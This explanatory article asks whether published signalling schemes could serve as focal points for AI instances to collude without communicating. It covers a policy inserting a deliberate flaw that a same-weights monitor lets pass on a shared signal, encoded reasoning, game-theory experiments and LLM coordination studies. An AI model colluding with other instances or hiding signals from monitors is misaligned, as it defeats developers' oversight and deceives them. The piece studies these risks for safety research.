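# Published signalling conventions as focal points for collusion between AI instances

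## What is the worry about published signalling schemes?

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text, much of it from the public internet. A company that has trained such a model usually runs many copies of it at once, called instances. Each instance has its own prompt (the instructions and material it receives) and its own context (everything it has read and written since). Instances of one model have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, but no instance can see what another reads or writes unless some channel connects them. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested whether instances could pass each other hints when they had the same weights but no shared memory and no access to each other's history.

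A signalling scheme is a rule that links a feature of a text to a hidden meaning. The books, papers and web pages that models learn from describe many such schemes. The worry is that two instances willing to act together against the people who run them could each learn the same scheme from these texts, and so understand one another without ever having discussed it.

This matters because developers now use AI instances to check other instances, which produce far more text than people can read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company used its Claude models as graders, monitors and scorers in the training and evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. A Claude model also reviewed code before it entered shared codebases, alongside a mandatory human review. By April, when Anthropic reported on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 was monitoring that model's use inside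 the company, and human researchers were reading roughly 50 flagged transcripts a week.

In such an arrangement, the policy is the instance that does the task, and the monitor is the instance that reviews its output. *Schelling coordination via agentic loops*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the developers' choice between two kinds of monitor. A trusted monitor is a model weaker than the policy, good enough to notice harmful output but too limited to deceive anyone, and it will miss subtle faults. A stronger model catches more of these faults, but it may be an untrusted monitor, meaning one capable enough that its developers cannot rule out that it would help the policy deceive them.

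The strongest available monitor is often the same model as the policy it monitors, or a predecessor from the same company. These models are trained on similar text with similar rewards, so a flaw in one may well be present in the other. According to Anthropic's April report, an agent that misbehaves only very rarely can still help to supervise others, provided the company expects their failures to be independent. Independence is more likely for some failures than for others. If training has given the policy a lasting goal that its developers did not want, another instance with the same weights has that goal too. But if the policy misbehaves only in response to an unusual prompt, a monitor with a different prompt may work as intended.

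Collusion here means joint action by two or more instances against the wishes of those who deploy them. Researchers disagree about what else the word should require. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines it about as broadly, as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that it may be hard to ascribe intent to the simpler ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires that the collaboration be secret and benefit the colluders at the expense of others, though it may be tacit. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) does not require the colluders to gain, partly because the agents in that year's Hugging Face incident did not obviously gain anything. It requires only that the agents communicate, explicitly or implicitly, and that someone outside the group end up worse off. Two instances that settle on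 a signal without any prior exchange still communicate in a sense when the policy writes the signal and the monitor reads it. If they gain and someone else loses, the case probably counts as collusion under any of these definitions.

### The colluders' problem

Suppose the policy deliberately puts a flaw into a piece of code, and the monitor is disposed to let it through. The monitor still has to distinguish this flaw from honest mistakes and from traps that developers plant to test whether it reports what it sees. If it stays silent about a trap, it exposes itself. Callum, who reviewed the literature on this subject during a fellowship at the research organisation Apart, explains that a common signal lets the monitor infer that a colluding policy put the flaw there on purpose.

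For this to work, both instances must treat the same feature as the signal and attach the same meaning to it. Neither can propose a scheme openly, because anyone reading their exchanges would see the proposal, so each has to work out alone what the other is likely to choose. If a hundred features would serve equally well and none stands out, two instances choosing independently will match once in a hundred attempts. If each picks one particular scheme six times in ten, they will match at least 36 times in a hundred. A mismatch is bad for the policy, because the monitor then has no reason to treat the flaw differently from any other. The two instances therefore need a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of an option that people choose because they expect others to find it the obvious one.

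The worry is that a published signalling scheme that many models have read about could serve as a focal point, while training pressure on a single model would not supply one. This argument depends on five premises, any of which could be false.

1. *The colluders need a shared signal.* This fails if the monitor simply passes everything the policy writes. Such a monitor would also pass the developers' traps, so it would not last long where developers set them, but not every developer does.
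2. *The instances cannot agree on a signal by talking.* This fails wherever they have a message board, a file or a memory in common that nobody inspects.
3. *Both instances know the published schemes.* This fails if a scheme appeared after one of the models had finished training, if the developer removed the text from the training data, or if the text was too rare to leave a trace. Anthropic's April report takes the general possibility seriously. The company redacted some details about its monitoring to keep them out of "future search and training data", and the mention of search is a reminder that a model with a browser can read what it did not learn in training.
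4. *Being known makes a scheme stand out.* A focal point, as *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) puts Schelling's idea, stands out in some way beyond the payoffs. Familiarity alone may not do this. If print offers fifty schemes and none is more prominent than the rest, the instances are nearly back where they started. A famous scheme has the further drawback that the developers have read about it too.
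5. *Pressure on one model gives the other nothing to match.* This fails when policy and monitor run on the same weights, since any habit that training gives to one it gives to both. It can also fail between different models, if one of them learned from the other's output.

A published scheme determines whether instances choose the same signal only if all five premises are true. If instances can talk to each other, don't need a signal, or share a habit from training, they can still collude, but the published text has little to do with it. If the models never learned the published schemes, or have no reason to prefer one of them, the text doesn't help them collude, and they need some other basis for coordinating.

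### Encoded reasoning and its two proposed sources

The contrast between published text and training pressure also comes up in discussions of single models. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Reasoning is encoded when its meaning differs from what a human reader would take from the words.

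*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes several things that resemble encoded reasoning. A chain of thought is unfaithful when the displayed reasoning does not match the real reasoning, which involves no code. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has inside innocent-looking text, without doing any of its thinking in the hidden form. Steganographic reasoning is more demanding because the model must work through a problem in a form that looks innocuous. The paper uses "encoded" only for illegible, undisguised reasoning, while the wider definition above also includes disguised reasoning.

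A signal from policy to monitor counts as messaging, because it can be very short and neither instance has to reason in it. This is worrying because the same experiments found messaging easier to learn than steganographic reasoning. Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. According to the paper, this may be because training has so far put too little direct pressure on the chain of thought to reward hiding anything there, because models have too little control over what they write in it, or because the skill is hard to learn even under pressure.

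The first proposed source of encoded reasoning is optimization pressure, the push that training rewards or penalties exert on a model's behaviour. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) made an early case that this pressure can teach a model things it has not read about. A model that learns from its own output under reward can acquire behaviour that is uncommon in human text, much as AlphaGo came to play Go better than the people whose games it had learned from. The model only has to stumble on the behaviour and be rewarded for it. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reported three demonstrations in which pressure on the chain of thought led to encoded reasoning.

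How much of this pressure exists in real training is less clear than it seemed at the start of 2026. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly reward them for making their reasoning look any particular way. It also reported that, in a test, replacing Opus 4.6's reasoning text with a paraphrase did not hinder its work on mathematics problems, which suggests that the model was not relying on hidden meaning in the exact wording there. The company did mention an indirect route. Early in training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some models far back in that line had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company's August report disclosed that it had exposed chain-of-thought reasoning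 to grading pressure "quite a lot".

Published text is the other proposed source. A model that has read how a code works might use it even if no reward pushed it to. But published text probably makes little difference for a single model. The same weights write the chain of thought and read it back, so a private code that no one has described works as well as a famous one, and a reward for correct answers will favour whichever the model finds first.

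Published signalling schemes might matter most for collusion, because the writer and the reader may be different models. A private code that the writer learned in training is just odd phrasing to a monitor with a different training history. A scheme that both models have read about could give them a shared code, which no amount of training pressure on the writer alone can do. This advantage shrinks as the two models become more alike, and it may vanish for two instances of one model.

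Some evidence supports this. Shirnin and Kudelya found that instances coordinated less well across model families than within one. Mixed pairs of models succeeded on between 40% and 83% of 30 word pairs, where chance would give 25%. The size of the gap is hard to estimate because the researchers chose word pairs on which each model already succeeded with itself, which guaranteed a same-model score of 100%. The result also doesn't show whether instances coordinate because they share weights or because they were trained on similar text. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same internet text, which may be why the mixed pairs mostly did better than chance.

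### Ability, willingness and opportunity

Even if every premise holds, two instances will collude only if they can coordinate, are willing to do so against their developers, and have an opportunity. People often mistake evidence about one of these conditions for evidence about the others.

Most of the experiments test ability. Shirnin and Kudelya explained the game to both instances and gave each its role, and they warn against concluding that similar behaviour would arise in ordinary use, where nobody sets such a goal. Callum similarly concluded from the literature that skill at coordinating does not by itself make a model dangerous, and that researchers should test whether models can coordinate towards a strategic aim in settings close to real deployment.

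Willingness here means a disposition to act, with or without a motive behind it. Anthropic tested for it by making Opus 4.6 the monitor in a few staged scenarios where a misaligned model might overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself. The company saw nothing of concern, but another Claude model did most of the grading. In April, Anthropic said that the similar scenarios it used for Mythos Preview were probably not particularly realistic. Collusion is one part of the company's wider assessment of whether its models might undermine its work. It rated that wider risk "very low but not negligible" in February. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low", which thezvi reads as a result of increased uncertainty rather than any particular finding.

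Anthropic argued in February that Opus 4.6 would have trouble spreading a complex plan, or the "collusion signals" to coordinate it, across many instances. The model's channels carry plain text, and automatic monitors or employees watch them. If a large piece of such information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, a person would probably come across it. This argument assumes that instances have to send each other the signals. If every instance has already seen a signalling scheme in its training data, they don't need to send it, and monitoring the channels would not stop them from sharing it. They would still have to send the plan, unless it is as simple as letting a flaw pass when it is marked with the signal.

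## How do people coordinate without talking?

People who need to match each other's choices without talking succeed far more often than chance would allow. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York City if the two had no prior understanding, could not communicate, and each knew that the other faced the same problem. A majority of his respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he also asked them to guess the time, virtually all of them chose noon.

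Grand Central has no special merit as a place to wait. Schelling thought his respondents might have chosen it because they were in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains arrive there. Each person will go wherever they expect to find the other, so asking where the other would naturally go doesn't help much. Each needs a focal point, and for most of these respondents it was Grand Central.

### Why equilibrium theory leaves a tie

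Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its standard test for a pair of choices is whether they form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Two people who both go to Grand Central pass this test, but so do two people who both go to the same street corner in Queens, since either would meet nobody by leaving for Grand Central alone. Every place in New York where the two could meet is an equilibrium, and a player can't use the test to choose among them.

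Game theorists have added rules for choosing between equilibria. One rule picks the equilibrium that gives every player the highest payoff, and another picks the one that is safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do. Both rules compare payoffs, so they leave a tie when every meeting place has the same payoff. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) points out that traditional theory leaves out the names of the options. People coordinate using those names, along with pictures, positions and precedents.

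To become a focal point, an option needs to be unique as well as prominent. Schelling gave people maps and asked them to choose a meeting place. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. Even if houses are more eye-catching than crossroads, two people choosing among three equally eye-catching houses have only one chance in three of meeting. By the same logic, a little-known signalling scheme that is the only one of its kind could serve colluders better than any of several famous ones.

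Ties may be easier to break than this suggests. In another puzzle, people had to vote for the candidate they expected to win a majority on a second ballot. In one version, two candidates had tied on the first ballot, which Schelling meant to show how hard it is to coordinate on a tie. Sixteen of 18 respondents voted for the same man, apparently because his name came earlier in the list. Extra information can also weaken a cue. When Schelling asked pairs of people to share a tax bill without talking and told them both incomes, most split it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most split it equally.

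### Measuring coordination

Researchers usually report results like these as a coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random made the same choice. If *n* people play and *m_j* of them choose option *j*, the index is:

*c* = Σ *m_j*(*m_j* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1), with the sum taken over all the options.

The formula subtracts one because nobody can be paired with themselves. A normalised index divides *c* by the match rate that random choice would produce. With *k* options that rate is 1/*k*, so the index is *k* times *c*. It equals 1 when people match only as often as chance predicts and *k* when everyone makes the same choice.

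Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails, with a prize for both players if they matched. Thirty-six said heads and six said tails, so the probability that two of them picked at random would match is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75. Dividing this by the chance rate of one half gives a normalised index of about 1.5 out of a possible 2. In a harder game, 24 of 41 people marked the upper-left square out of sixteen. Counting only matches among those 24, the probability of a match is about 0.34, more than five times the chance rate of one in sixteen.

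He also tried games in which the players wanted different outcomes. Player A won $3 and player B won $2 if both said heads, and the prizes were reversed if both said tails. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's. Because each pair has one player from each group, the match rate is (16/22 × 15/22) + (6/22 × 7/22), or about 58%, compared with 50% by chance and 75% in the game with equal prizes. At these rates an A player would earn about $1.66 a game on average and a B player about $1.25. Each would average $1.25 if both tossed coins, so only the A player would gain.

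A stronger cue, alphabetical order, produced better coordination. Three players each held one of the letters A, B and C, and all three had to write the letters in the same order to win anything. The player whose letter came first would get $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Nine of 12 A players, 10 of 12 B players and 14 of 16 C players wrote ABC, so the order was most common among the C players, who stood to gain least from it. At these rates, a randomly chosen group of one A, one B and one C player would all write ABC about 55% of the time, compared with about a 3% chance of agreeing on any order if each player chose at random.

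Schelling called his sample unscientific. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) tested his idea in a controlled experiment. One group answered open questions however they liked, while another tried to match a partner's answers to the same questions. Geurts (2015) reproduces some of the results in lecture slides.

| Question | Top answer when choosing freely | Top answer when trying to match | How often free choosers gave that answer |
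|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose, 35.2% | Rose, 66.7% | 35.2% |
| Any year | 1971, 8.0% | 1990, 61.1% | 6.8% |
| Any colour | Blue, 38.6% | Red, 58.9% | 33.0% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11.4% | 1, 40.0% | 4.5% |

Nobody can calculate how often two people would match by chance when they can name any positive number, so the free choosers provide the baseline for these questions. Going by the most common answers, two free choosers would name the same number about 3% of the time, and two people trying to match would do so about 20% of the time. For flowers, the rates are about 16% and nearly 50%.

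The top answer changed for three of the four questions. Some of the free choosers may have written down the year they were born, which is a poor guide to what a partner will write. People who wanted to match therefore did more than report their own favourites or guess other people's. If they had correctly guessed and followed other people's favourites, they would have answered blue and 7.

### Two accounts of how people do it

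Level-k models explain coordination by how many steps ahead each player thinks. A level-0 player picks whatever comes to mind. A level-1 player expects others to do that and picks the option they are most likely to pick. A level-2 player expects to face level-1 players, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy models are similar, but each player expects to face a mixture of all the lower levels. In both, people coordinate because they have similar ideas about what comes to other people's minds.

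Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a different account, called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" before asking what the other player will do. They look for the rule that would serve both players best if both followed it, then follow it. Choosing the number 1 fits this account well, because "write the smallest positive number" allows only one answer, while "write a number people like" allows several. The rule that would lead players to red is less clear. Level-k theory can still explain both answers if players misjudge what others would freely choose.

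Team reasoning and level-k reasoning can predict different choices. Suppose two players win $10 each if they match on either of two options that look identical, or $9 each if they match on a third option that looks different. If both choose from the identical pair, they will match only half the time and win an average of $5 each, so team reasoning recommends the third option. A level-1 player who expects the other to choose at random has the same chance of a match with every option, and so will choose one of the $10 options.

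In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) tested games of this general form. Players were more inclined towards team reasoning when the best option for the team also shared the money more equally, and less inclined when the other options would have paid both players more, as in the example. Earlier evidence was also mixed. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) reported one experiment that strongly supported team reasoning and another that supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People probably use both kinds of reasoning, depending on the game. Researchers have since given language models questions from the 2010 experiments, which took place in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

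If AI instances that wish to collude coordinate as level-k models describe, each needs a good idea of what the other would choose without much thought. Two copies of one model could predict this from their own inclinations, even without a published convention. If the instances coordinate through team reasoning, they need a rule that stands out as the one to follow, and a well-known published convention could supply it even to models with different inclinations.

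Both accounts leave open which options will stand out. Wolff (2017) warns that researchers cannot assume it is obvious in advance what participants in an experiment will find salient. *A notion of prominence for games* (2021) proposes estimating an option's prominence from how often its name occurs in large collections of text, such as Google Books, and tests this in several kinds of game with players from different cultures. If this holds for signalling schemes, the ones mentioned most often would stand out most. But word frequency would explain why people trying to name the same colour moved from blue to red only if red is also the more common word.

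### When the players want different things

Schelling's $3 and $2 game suggested that focal points work less well when players' interests diverge. Crawford and colleagues found that a much smaller difference in prizes can have this effect. They asked people to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T building. With equal prizes, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, which implies a match rate of 82%. The researchers then changed the prizes to $100 for one player and $101 for the other, depending on the building. Only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If the two roles were about equally common, that implies a match rate of at most 52%, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

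In the level-k explanation, each player expects the other to choose the building that pays the other more, so each gives way and they end up in different places. An extra dollar is trivial beside a $100 prize, but it gives the players something to consider besides the building's fame. The researchers also found that the pattern of failures changed in complicated ways with the size of the difference, and a larger difference did not always make coordination worse.

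These results also have limits. The instructions, which Crawford and colleagues reproduce in a web appendix, asked people to imagine that they were playing the game. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied how much money was at stake. Larger stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the salient option when the prizes were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. Match rates in the unequal games were close to the predictions of both the level-k model and the mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises in the proportions that leave the other indifferent. In Schelling's $3 and $2 game, that equilibrium would produce a match 48% of the time, slightly less often than tossing coins. Cues have more effect in some other games with conflicting interests. When experimenters present the task as dividing a sum of money, even details that don't change the payoffs have strong effects.

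Two instances that share a goal and care only that the monitor understands the policy are like players with equal prizes. The comparison is weaker if they are different models with different aims, or if one scheme is riskier for the policy and another is riskier for the monitor. The human results suggest that a famous scheme might be much less useful in those cases, but a language model might not respond to a small difference in payoff as the human participants did.

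### Conventions and common knowledge

A focal point can solve a coordination problem the first time two people meet it. If they keep meeting it, the solution may become a convention. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defines a convention as a regular way of acting in a recurring situation, where almost everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and wants to conform provided the others do. He also requires that a different regularity would have worked about as well. Driving on the right meets this requirement because driving on the left would also work if everyone did it.

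Lewis treated signals in the same way. His best-known example is the plan to hang lanterns in a Boston church, one if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea. The man with the lanterns had a rule for turning what he saw into a signal, and the riders had a rule for turning the signal into action. Reversing both rules would have worked equally well. Three situations and three signals allow six perfect systems, and a sender and receiver who settle on different ones will misunderstand each other. Past use normally determines which system people follow. If nobody has ever used a signalling scheme in a research paper, it is only a proposed convention, and two instances that have read it still need a reason to expect each other to adopt it.

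Lewis also required common knowledge. Everyone must know that people conform, know that the others know it, and so on without end. This is much stronger than everyone knowing the same fact. Suppose two friends each receive an anonymous letter telling them to meet at the fountain, and neither knows that the other got one. Both have the same information, but neither has much reason to expect the other to come. Telling each friend about the other's letter would help, but the first would still wonder whether the second knows that the first has been told.

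The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 how much the missing steps can matter in theory. In his electronic mail game, two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. Usually the safe action is best for both. Occasionally the situation changes and both would gain from taking the risky action, but a player who takes it alone loses more than they could have gained. Only the first player sees the change. Her computer then emails the second player, whose computer confirms receipt, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost.

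Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. If the second player hears nothing, he assumes that nothing has changed, which is nearly always correct, and plays safe. If the first player sends her message and gets no reply, either her message got lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the reply got lost (a 0.99% chance). The first is slightly more likely, so she would probably be taking the risk alone, and she plays safe too. If the second player receives her message but no answer to his reply, he faces the same odds and also plays safe. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through, so even after a million confirmations, two perfectly rational players would not take the risky action, though both would take it if they had common knowledge of the change.

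People who coordinate on Grand Central are evidently not reasoning this way. The proof needs players who follow the chain of beliefs to its end, but a level-2 player stops after two steps. Someone who acts on the odds alone can take the risky action when the probability of a match exceeds *L* / (*L* + *M*), where *M* is the gain from success and *L* is the loss from failure. In Schelling's game with equal prizes, a player who said heads would match about six people in seven. At those odds, the risk is worth taking if a failure loses less than about six times what a success gains. A policy that expects a mismatch to get it shut down would need much better odds, and common knowledge of a scheme would improve them.

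The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies produce this kind of knowledge. People at a coronation see both the king and everyone else watching him. Television advertising during a very popular broadcast works similarly, because each viewer knows that millions of others are watching. This helps sell products that people want only if others buy them too. If the same advertisement were sent privately to the same number of people, they would learn just as much about the product but much less about whether others had seen it.

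Schelling used the same idea in one of his puzzles. One person loses $16 and another finds it, and they can keep the money only if their written claims add up to no more than $16. A respected mediator suggests $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder, and tells each that he is making the same suggestion to the other. All 15 people who played this game followed his advice. His suggestion was useful mainly because each player knew the other had heard it.

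Publishing something can also make it shared knowledge, but less reliably, because readers know there are other readers but don't see them. The more famous a book is, the more safely a reader can assume that a stranger knows it. Two AI instances might both know a signalling scheme from an obscure paper but have no reason to expect each other to know it. If many authors have discussed the scheme, each instance has better reason to expect the other to know it and to reason the same way. Fame matters less between copies of one model, because an instance that knows it is dealing with a copy can use its own knowledge to infer what the other has learned. But developers may know a famous scheme too, and firms that collude through public announcements face a similar difficulty.

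## Can language models coordinate without talking?

Language models can match each other's choices without exchanging messages, at least in simple and harmless games, and they often do it more reliably than people. But models also tend to give similar answers when nobody asks them to match, so a high match rate may reflect only this tendency.

The early results are hard to interpret. Callum describes two studies from 2024. In one, GPT-4 agreed almost perfectly when it had to name heads or tails, where random answers would match half the time. In the other, models agreed on a whole number in about 50% of attempts. Callum could not establish from the papers which number games the models had played or how many numbers they could choose from. A 50% match rate is no better than chance with two numbers, but fifty times better than chance with a hundred. Callum also gives no figure for how often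 the models would have agreed without trying, which matters because a model that always answers heads will match its copy every time without considering the other player.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* provides a better baseline. Ido Aharon, Emanuele La Malfa, Michael Wooldridge and Sarit Kraus gave models the questions from the 2010 experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city's set has 14 questions, each with a short list of options. One Nottingham question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, all worth 10 points.

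The researchers asked every question with three different instructions. Under "pick", the player chooses an option, with no mention of a partner. Under "guess", the player guesses what a partner will choose. Under "coordinate", both players earn points if they choose the same option and nothing if they don't. The original participants had human partners, while each model was told that its partner was another language model. Comparing "coordinate" with "pick" gives an idea of how much agreement comes from trying to match.

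The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options. They shuffled the options because models tend to choose whichever comes first, but shuffling doesn't remove the problem entirely. If the three orders of a five-option question each begin with a different option, a model that always picks the first will still give the same answer in about a third of all pairs of runs. Its normalised coordination index would be about 1.6, where 1 is chance and 5 is perfect agreement.

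The experiments included more than 20 models. The main results cover three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and a smaller and a larger version of OpenAI's GPT-oss. All seven are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and show their full chain of thought. The researchers also tested three closed models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but the study's conclusions rest mostly on the open-weight ones.

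The table gives the normalised index for people and for two of the model families, averaged over the questions for each city.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
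| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' lead over people is largest under "pick", when nobody is trying to match, and the models gain less from trying to coordinate. People in Nottingham went from 1.20 to 2.18 when they had to coordinate, while Llama rose from 2.21 to 2.50 and Qwen from 1.99 to 2.14. In both cities, Llama models agreed less when guessing a partner's choice than when picking.

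These figures pool the answers of models within each family. In Nottingham, people clearly did better than all seven models pooled together. Aharon and colleagues write that people there also beat the individual families at guessing and coordinating, but their averages for Llama and Qwen support this only for Qwen under "coordinate", and by a very small margin.

### Where people did better

The largest gaps came on three Nottingham questions, TN1, TN7 and TN11. On TN1, which is about times of the week, people who had to guess or coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers.

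The options in TN7 are Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida by a large margin and matched about 58% of the time in the "coordinate" condition. The models picked the first place on the list almost every time.

In TN11, the options are to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who had to coordinate mostly chose money and matched about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and matched about 54% of the time, slightly less than their 56% in the "pick" condition.

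Aharon and colleagues think people did better here because they drew on culture and experience, which reach models only through text. To see which cues people and models used, they had GPT-5.2 sort the options into four groups: the only one with some property, the only one without it, the one in the middle, and the one at an extreme. They then compared people's choices with those of the larger GPT-oss model. In Nottingham the model mostly chose central options, while people used three of the four kinds of cue. In Amsterdam the model's choices were spread more evenly across the groups. A list of prizes has no obvious centre, so this result depends heavily on how GPT-5.2 sorted the options.

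Models also used patterns that few people would notice. When guessing which year a partner would say from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

These differences make people and models poor partners for each other. In the "coordinate" condition in Nottingham, a sample that mixed people's answers with the larger GPT-oss model's had a normalised index 0.87 lower than a sample of people alone. This wouldn't hinder two instances trying to collude, since they only need to match each other. An option that seems obvious to models but not to people might even work better for them, because human overseers would be less likely to expect it.

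### Longer reasoning did not help

Earlier research suggests that people coordinate better when they think more about the task. Aharon and colleagues tested whether the same is true of GPT-oss, which can be set to low, medium or high reasoning. Higher settings did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an increasingly elaborate argument, then chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled.

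Sometimes the larger model's reasoning led it to an unusual answer. When the prompt told it to think like someone from Nottingham, the model on high reasoning often chose 1978 from the list of years, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. That year does have a connection with the city, but 2000 would be a more natural choice for most people.

A longer search turns up more reasons for choosing each option, and two instances may settle on different options. Stronger models may therefore not find a common signal just by reasoning for longer. A well-known signalling scheme might help by giving them a place to stop searching, but these experiments did not test this.

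Choosing the first option can work as a coordination rule when both players read the same description. In an example from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a model has to match another player on Alpha or Beta. It reasons that it needs a Schelling point and chooses Alpha, which comes first both in the alphabet and in the description. The researchers observed that most models coordinate this way. But a policy and a monitor have different prompts, so the option that comes first for one may not come first for the other. Alphabetical order would be more dependable if both had the same list.

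### Different models and a shared prompt

Models matched more often within a family than across families because their answers varied less. Companies may run models from several families together, so Aharon and colleagues tried three prompts that might help unrelated models agree. One recommended the option most unlike the others. Another described the four kinds of cue and told the model which to prefer. The third referred to local culture. Its "coordinate" version told the model that it was from Nottingham, that its partner was a person from Nottingham, and that it should choose what the two of them would like.

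Only the prompt about culture made much difference to the mixed group's overall scores. It raised the group's agreement in Nottingham above that of people. On TN1, models with this prompt nearly always chose Saturday night and matched about 95% of the time.

This gives some support to the claim about published schemes, because it shows that different models can converge once they have a common reference point. But the researchers gave every model that reference point in the same words, whereas two colluding instances would each have to think of it independently.

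The culture prompt didn't help with question TN7. The prompt recommending an unusual option did, because it led the models to Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. With that prompt, they matched at least 95% of the time when asked to "pick" or "guess", but only 57% of the time, about as often as people, when asked to "coordinate". The most useful prompt varied by question, and models sometimes agreed less when they were trying to match.

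Models from different companies may also disagree about what stands out. In another experiment, the researchers used records of 65 searches for missing hikers and asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether each hiker had turned up at a place that stood out on the map, such as a trail junction or shoreline. GPT-5.5 judged that 36 had, and Gemini judged that 19 had. Gemini may have applied a stricter standard, but two instances trying to pick the same obvious option need similar standards as well as similar knowledge.

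### When models must think of the options

The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions come with a list of options, which colluders would not have. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. One group of people only had to give a valid answer, a second earned a bonus for matching a random partner's answer, and a third earned a bonus for giving a different answer from their partner's. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of the three conditions, with no memory between runs. The researchers told the models in the prompt what would earn a reward, but did not pay them.

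The table shows how often two players gave the same answer, averaged over the questions.

| Pair | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Rewarding matches raised the match rate by 17 percentage points for people, 14 for copies of one model and 16 for different models. By this measure, the models were no better than people at adjusting their answers. They matched more often because their answers were already more similar without the reward. The comparison slightly disadvantages the copies, which had less room to improve.

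The models did adjust, though. They answered the number question with 1 about 6% of the time when they had no reason to match, and 79% of the time when they did. E, the most common letter in English text, went from their fifth most popular letter to half of their letter choices. Like the people in the 1994 experiment, the models gave up their usual answers for ones that a partner might find more obvious.

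The prompts for matching and differing also included an instruction to think thoroughly, which the plain prompt did not, so some of the change may come from the extra thinking. Extra thinking can't easily explain all of the change, because agreement rose in one condition and fell in the other.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. When copies had a reason to match, agreement rose from 61% to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 89% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed more than 90% of the time in all three conditions, including the one that rewarded differing, so strategy probably explains little of its high score for matching.

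When trying to coordinate, models that reason before answering matched about as often as models that don't, although they agreed less when simply picking an answer. This is broadly consistent with the GPT-oss results. Reasoning may help a model adjust to a partner, but it also seems to make its ordinary answers more varied.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by only about 1.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the models devoted more of their written reasoning to finding a uniquely obvious answer. Perhaps the models already assumed that another language model would choose much as they would.

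Adding randomness didn't remove the models' advantage either. Agreement rose at the lowest settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. It fell slightly at the highest settings, but models still matched more often than people.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, covers more models and developers but is less informative about first attempts. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, one of which was a focal-point game. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. Cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma varied far more, from 1.5% to 71.5%, so models that coordinate about equally well can differ greatly in how willing they are to give up an advantage for a partner.

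The coordination rates combine six games, and Affonso gives no separate result for the focal-point game. In one of the six, matching pennies, one player wins only when the choices differ. The players also saw the results of earlier rounds, which let them settle into a pattern by trial and error. Colluders without a channel may not get that practice. The nine frontier models, the most capable in the study, played only against fixed programs, and a model can match a program that always makes the same choice by noticing what it does.

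### When interests partly conflict

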